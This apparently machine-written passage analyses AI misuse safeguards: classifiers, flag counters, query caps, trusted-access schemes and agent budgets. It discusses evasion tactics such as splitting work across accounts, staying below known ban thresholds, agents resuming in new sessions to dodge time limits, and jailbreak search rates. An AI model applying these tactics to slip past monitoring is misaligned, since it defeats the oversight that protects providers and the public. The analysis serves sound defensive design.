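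The three-hour exemption could make users less safe if it covered the whole law. A companion app could cut users off at three hours, lose little business, and avoid the duty to have a crisis protocol, which a suicidal teenager may need in the first ten minutes. Users could also start again after a short pause unless the law set a minimum break. The memory exemption would similarly reward companies for discarding earlier warning signs. A legislature could keep most of the legal benefit by exempting these services only from duties meant to reduce long use, such as break reminders, while requiring all of them to have a crisis protocol.

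## Published systems that combine both kinds

OpenAI and Anthropic have described in some detail how their safeguards fit together. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers check conversations and can stop an answer partway through. If an account triggers enough warnings, OpenAI looks at it more closely and may restrict or ban it.

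Combining the two kinds of safeguard makes most sense against attackers who need help many times. OpenAI is less worried about a single answer on biological weapons getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored advice. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) similarly assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, which gives the company time to connect the requests. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker where a little help would be enough.

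### Counting first, reading second

A service can use a count to choose whose messages to examine more closely. In the invented service with a million accounts, 90 accounts mass-produced scam messages. Suppose a reviewer who reads an account's messages recognises 95 percent of the scammers but wrongly accuses 1 percent of everyone else.

| Accounts reviewed | Scammers caught | Harmless accounts accused | Share of accusations that are correct |
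|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | About 86 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| The 4,990 that send over 500 messages per day | About 86 | 49 | 64% |

The reviewer is no more accurate in the second row. The count raises the base rate among the accounts under review and keeps the messages of more than 99 percent of users from being read. But a scammer who spreads the work over four accounts escapes review, as do the ten people who each ask one dangerous question.

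Anthropic's distillation investigations worked partly in this order, since shared payment cards and coordinated timing helped reveal which accounts belonged together. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also describes automated systems that analyse both what users write and how they behave. But the two companies' published thresholds mostly apply to activity that a classifier has already flagged as suspicious, not to volume alone.

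A content rule can also depend on quantity. Astra's monitors restrict "scaled" searches by AI agents for software vulnerabilities, unless OpenAI has approved the user for security work. A monitor that checks one request at a time could miss the scale of a search, because a single request may look much the same whether the agent is searching one program or a thousand.

### Flags that add up

The opposite order is easier to find in the companies' documents. A classifier reads each request, and a counter adds up the classifier's flags. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes such a system for businesses that build products on GPT-5. The classifier assigns each request a risk level. If a business's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and e-mails the business a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the business loses access to the model.

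The consequences of a flag differ from one system to another.

| System | Trigger | Response | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 for businesses | Repeated high-risk requests | Warning, then loss of access | Stop the requests before the deadline |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity models for businesses | Suspicious activity above a threshold | Temporary suspension | Appeal, or wait up to seven days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, early 2026 | Signs of suspicious security work | A weaker model answers | Verify identity |
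| Claude Fable | A blocked request | An Opus model takes over the conversation | Switch back by hand |

The last response is the mildest, but Anthropic warns that a user who switches back to Fable may trigger the safeguard again, because the original request is still part of the conversation. Editing the earlier message often helps.

A safeguard that relies on a count must also define whether the count applies to each user or to the whole organisation. A tutoring company could lose access for all 50,000 of its students because of one student's questions. To avoid this, a business can attach a code identifying the individual user, called a "safety identifier", to each request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that OpenAI may then suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation.

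Past flags can also change how the safeguards treat the next message. OpenAI switches Astra to a stricter setting for accounts it considers high-risk, and this setting refuses most security requests that have both harmless and harmful uses. This makes some sense, because a request from an account with many flags is more likely to be harmful than the same request from an average account. But a researcher whom the classifier has misjudged will get more refusals. If those refusals also count as flags, the first few mistakes could lead to a ban.

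OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, which describes the GPT-5.3-Codex system, announced a plan to move from acting on whole accounts to checking individual requests in most cases. Astra's safeguards still include both, though OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool".

### How long it takes to find a gap

Anthropic's red-team results allow a rough estimate of what a query cap adds to a classifier. The testers found one serious gap in the production system in about 198,000 queries. If an attacker found gaps at the same rate and the provider allowed 500 queries per account per day, finding one gap with a single account would take about 400 days on average.

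| Accounts | Queries per day | Average time to find a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 396 days |
| 10 | 5,000 | 40 days |
| 100 | 50,000 | 4 days |

The attacker also needs labour. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 1,736 hours on their attempts, at about 114 queries per hour. At that rate, one person could use up one account's allowance in a little over four hours. Using up the allowances of 100 accounts would take about 55 people working eight hours a day, or software that writes the queries.

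Bans change the calculation much more than the cap does. Suppose, for illustration, the classifier flags one in ten of the attacker's queries and the provider bans an account after five flags. The average account then lasts 50 queries, so the daily cap hardly matters. With 100 accounts, the attacker gets about 5,000 queries and has a 2.5 percent chance of finding a gap before losing the last account. Finding a gap would take 3,960 accounts on average. Few individuals could get that many, but one reseller network that Anthropic investigated was running more than 20,000.

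Flags need to expire so that honest users are not banned for the system's mistakes. The production system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary queries, so someone who sends 100 queries per day would collect five flags in about 100 days. If flags never expired, the provider would eventually ban almost every regular user. If they expired after a week, and the mistakes were random, only about one such user in 30,000 would have five flags at the end of any week.

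#### Why these figures are only illustrative

The calculation gives every query the same independent chance of success, but testers learn from refusals and differ greatly in skill. The person who found the gap needed 30 hours. At the average pace, that is roughly 3,400 queries, which would take one account a week under the cap instead of 396 days. Anthropic reports that only four people answered all eight questions in its public challenge, and that they needed 50 hours on average.

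A single discovery is also weak evidence about the average rate. Even if the tries had been independent, one success in 198,000 would be consistent with a true rate from about one in 36,000 to one in 8 million.

The cap also stops helping once the attacker has found a gap. Someone who needs dozens of answers over several weeks can easily stay below 500 queries per day. The delay is useful only if the provider notices the search and closes the gap. Anthropic runs slower, more powerful classifiers afterward to look for jailbreaks that the live ones missed, and says it can often adjust the live classifiers within one to ten days. Against a tester as good as the one who succeeded, a cap that stretches 30 hours of work over a week could give Anthropic barely enough time to respond.

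### Access for verified users

A system that counts flags is hardest on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's safeguards on biology requests. According to OpenAI, the safeguards allowed 95.3 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 99 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A biologist who sent 100 similar requests a day would get about five refusals. If each refusal counted as a flag, the rule in the example above would ban the biologist on the first day.

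Developers try to solve this by finding out who is asking. Individuals who apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's scheme for security work, must pass a government identity check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* adds that they need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that makes it harder for a thief to log in.

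Trusted access can greatly reduce refusals. With standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows a software flaw is real). With Daybreak Blue, the first tier of trusted access, it completed 92 percent. For requests to red-team computer systems, the rate rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. Under Blue, Astra still fully completed only 3.5 percent of a separate set of advanced security requests, many of which presumably fell outside the tier's intended scope.

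Those figures are from September, and OpenAI has since made the scheme stricter. By late November, Blue approval alone no longer reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra or its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. To get fewer refusals on either model, an organisation now needs a higher tier, Daybreak Red, which individuals generally can't apply for. Even approved users get the standard safeguards until somebody turns on the looser ones, and they may not resell their access or use it in products for customers.

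Verified identity can loosen limits on quantity as well as content. Trusted users may get help with the large-scale vulnerability research that Astra's monitors block for everyone else. Anthropic similarly raises its ordinary rate limits as a customer builds up a history.

Anthropic also exempts some customers from its weapons classifiers. Its staff manually check whether each organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and has good information security. An exempt account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so Anthropic pays outside firms to watch black markets for access keys stolen from these organisations. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Google also gives vetted defenders access to a security model it withholds from the general public.

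#### Who gets left out

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations about themselves and how they plan to use the models. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, an overlapping scheme for selected institutions, acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

These schemes treat belonging to a well-run institution as a proxy for good intentions. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, objects that this could shut out ordinary academics at universities outside the major research centres, for example in Brazil. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but the reasoning is sound. A small laboratory may do equally careful research but have nobody who can document its security controls. An employee of an approved company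 may also have bad intentions, which is presumably why OpenAI still monitors trusted users and blocks the riskiest requests.

### Budgets for AI agents

An AI agent works in a loop in which the model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The software can stop the agent after 50 steps, two hours, or $20 of spending. All three limits are content-blind, so they still work if a classifier misjudges what the agent is doing. They limit how long a mistake can continue, but they can't prevent a single harmful action, such as deleting a database on the first step.

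Budgets therefore work best as a backup to checks on the actions themselves. OpenAI advises developers of agents that can take sensitive security actions to compare each proposed action with what the customer has authorised, and to pause risky or unclear ones until a person approves them. If no reviewer is available, the agent should not go ahead. This is safer than continuing, but a job that needs approval at 2 a.m. may stall until morning.

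OpenAI's setup checklist for organisations with trusted access includes "usage or budget limits", though the right limit depends on the work. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks. Of these, 970 cost less than $5 each, and 25 are legitimate but cost between $5 and $20. On the other five, the agent gets stuck in a loop and would keep spending until somebody noticed.

| Limit per task | Legitimate tasks left unfinished | Money spent on unfinished tasks |
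|---|---|---|
| $5 | 25 | $150 |
| $20 | 0 | $100 |

With the lower limit, less work gets finished and more money is wasted, because the company pays for 25 legitimate tasks and gets nothing from them. A better design would pause at $5 and ask whether to continue. Someone would have to review 30 requests, but all the legitimate tasks could finish.

#### What a tighter budget costs

Tests of AI agents use similar limits, mainly to make results comparable. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent has one H100 chip and five hours to improve a small language model. The full version of the test allows ten hours. In another test, the agent solves machine-learning problems and may check its score on each at most three times.

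Some of the results suggest how much a tighter token limit would lower a model's success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol scored up to 79.1 percent on a test of finding vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript. GPT-6 Sol did about as well for the same number of output tokens, but its best score was only 66.3 percent because it used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol did to reach its best score. Limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to the number of tokens GPT-6 Sol used would therefore have reduced its successes by roughly a sixth. By the same reasoning, the reduction would have been more than a quarter on ExploitGym, a test of writing working exploits.

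Those successes would have been useful to attackers as well as defenders, and neither a token limit nor a time limit can separate the two. OpenAI reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a specially protected operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours. A two-hour limit might have prevented that, but it would also stop a two-day software project.

An agent can also get around a time limit by saving its notes and continuing in a new session, much as a user can get around an account limit by splitting work across accounts. The espionage group that used Claude in 2025 already had software that divided each attack into small tasks, so a limit on steps per task would probably have made little difference. A customer-wide spending limit is harder to avoid because it covers all of a customer's sessions, but an attacker can still get around it by opening another account.

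### When the layers fail together

Two safeguards protect much better than one only if they fail in different circumstances. Suppose a daily cap and a flag counter each stop 90 percent of attackers. If their failures are independent, 1 percent of attackers get past both. But if both fail against the same attackers, those who open new accounts, 10 percent get past both, as many as would get past either one alone.

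Caps and flag counters often share this weakness because both add up activity per account. Safety identifiers have it too, since the business that sends the requests assigns them. OpenAI asks businesses to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. If a business doesn't, a blocked user can register again and get a new identifier with no flags. Douceur warned about a similar problem, in which a system depends on an identity scheme that somebody else controls.

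#### One setting that disabled two safeguards

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a more serious shared failure, which Anthropic discovered in its own systems. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use turned off blocking of biological weapons content on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. It also turned off logging of flagged conversations, so nobody could review them later.

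About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted these people, but Anthropic concluded that many of those companies could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

After discovering the problem, Anthropic had a Claude model check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic therefore thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, but now thinks similar gaps are more likely to exist elsewhere.

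The system had treated everyone on the platform as trusted, and both safeguards depended on that decision. The classifiers had not failed. A separate log that the setting couldn't turn off might have revealed the problem months earlier.

#### Known thresholds

An attacker who knows that five flags lead to a ban can stop at four. In the worked example, if flags expire after a week, each account can send about 40 queries per week without reaching the limit. An attacker with 100 accounts can then send about 4,000 queries per week and finds a gap after almost a year on average. With 1,000 accounts, the search takes about five weeks.

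Once an attacker knows the threshold, the ban in effect becomes a strict rate limit. The attack still takes much longer than the four days that 100 accounts would need under the cap alone, so the ban still helps. But a patient attacker who knows the threshold can succeed with far fewer than 3,960 accounts.

OpenAI omits information that could help attackers from its public account of the safeguards, and says its thresholds vary between products and will change. But honest customers need some of the same information. A warning e-mail gives a business time to find the user causing trouble, but an attacker who receives one also learns to slow down.

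#### Flags without enough reviewers

Human review can correct a classifier's mistakes only if the reviewers keep up. Suppose a service produces 5,000 flags per day and its reviewers can handle 4,000. After 30 days, 30,000 flags are waiting, and a new one will wait more than a week if reviewers take them in order. Before anyone reviews that flag, a tester as skilled as the one who broke Anthropic's production system could have finished the search from a single account.

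Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 per day, so people almost certainly did not review each account before it was banned. It received 398,000 appeals in the same period. If a person spent ten minutes on each appeal, the work would take about 46 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

Anthropic reversed 42,000 of those bans, or 10.6 percent of the number of appeals. In the previous six months, it had received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or 3.3 percent. The bans may have become less accurate, or more of the people with good reasons to appeal may have done so. In either case, tens of thousands of people lost their accounts by mistake and had to wait to get them back.

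A provider has to decide whether a flagged account stays open while it awaits review. If it does, a backlog gives an attacker more time. OpenAI may instead suspend access to its cybersecurity models during the review, for up to seven days, and it warns that the system will sometimes flag legitimate research. A backlog then keeps a wrongly flagged security researcher locked out for longer, perhaps while responding to an attack.
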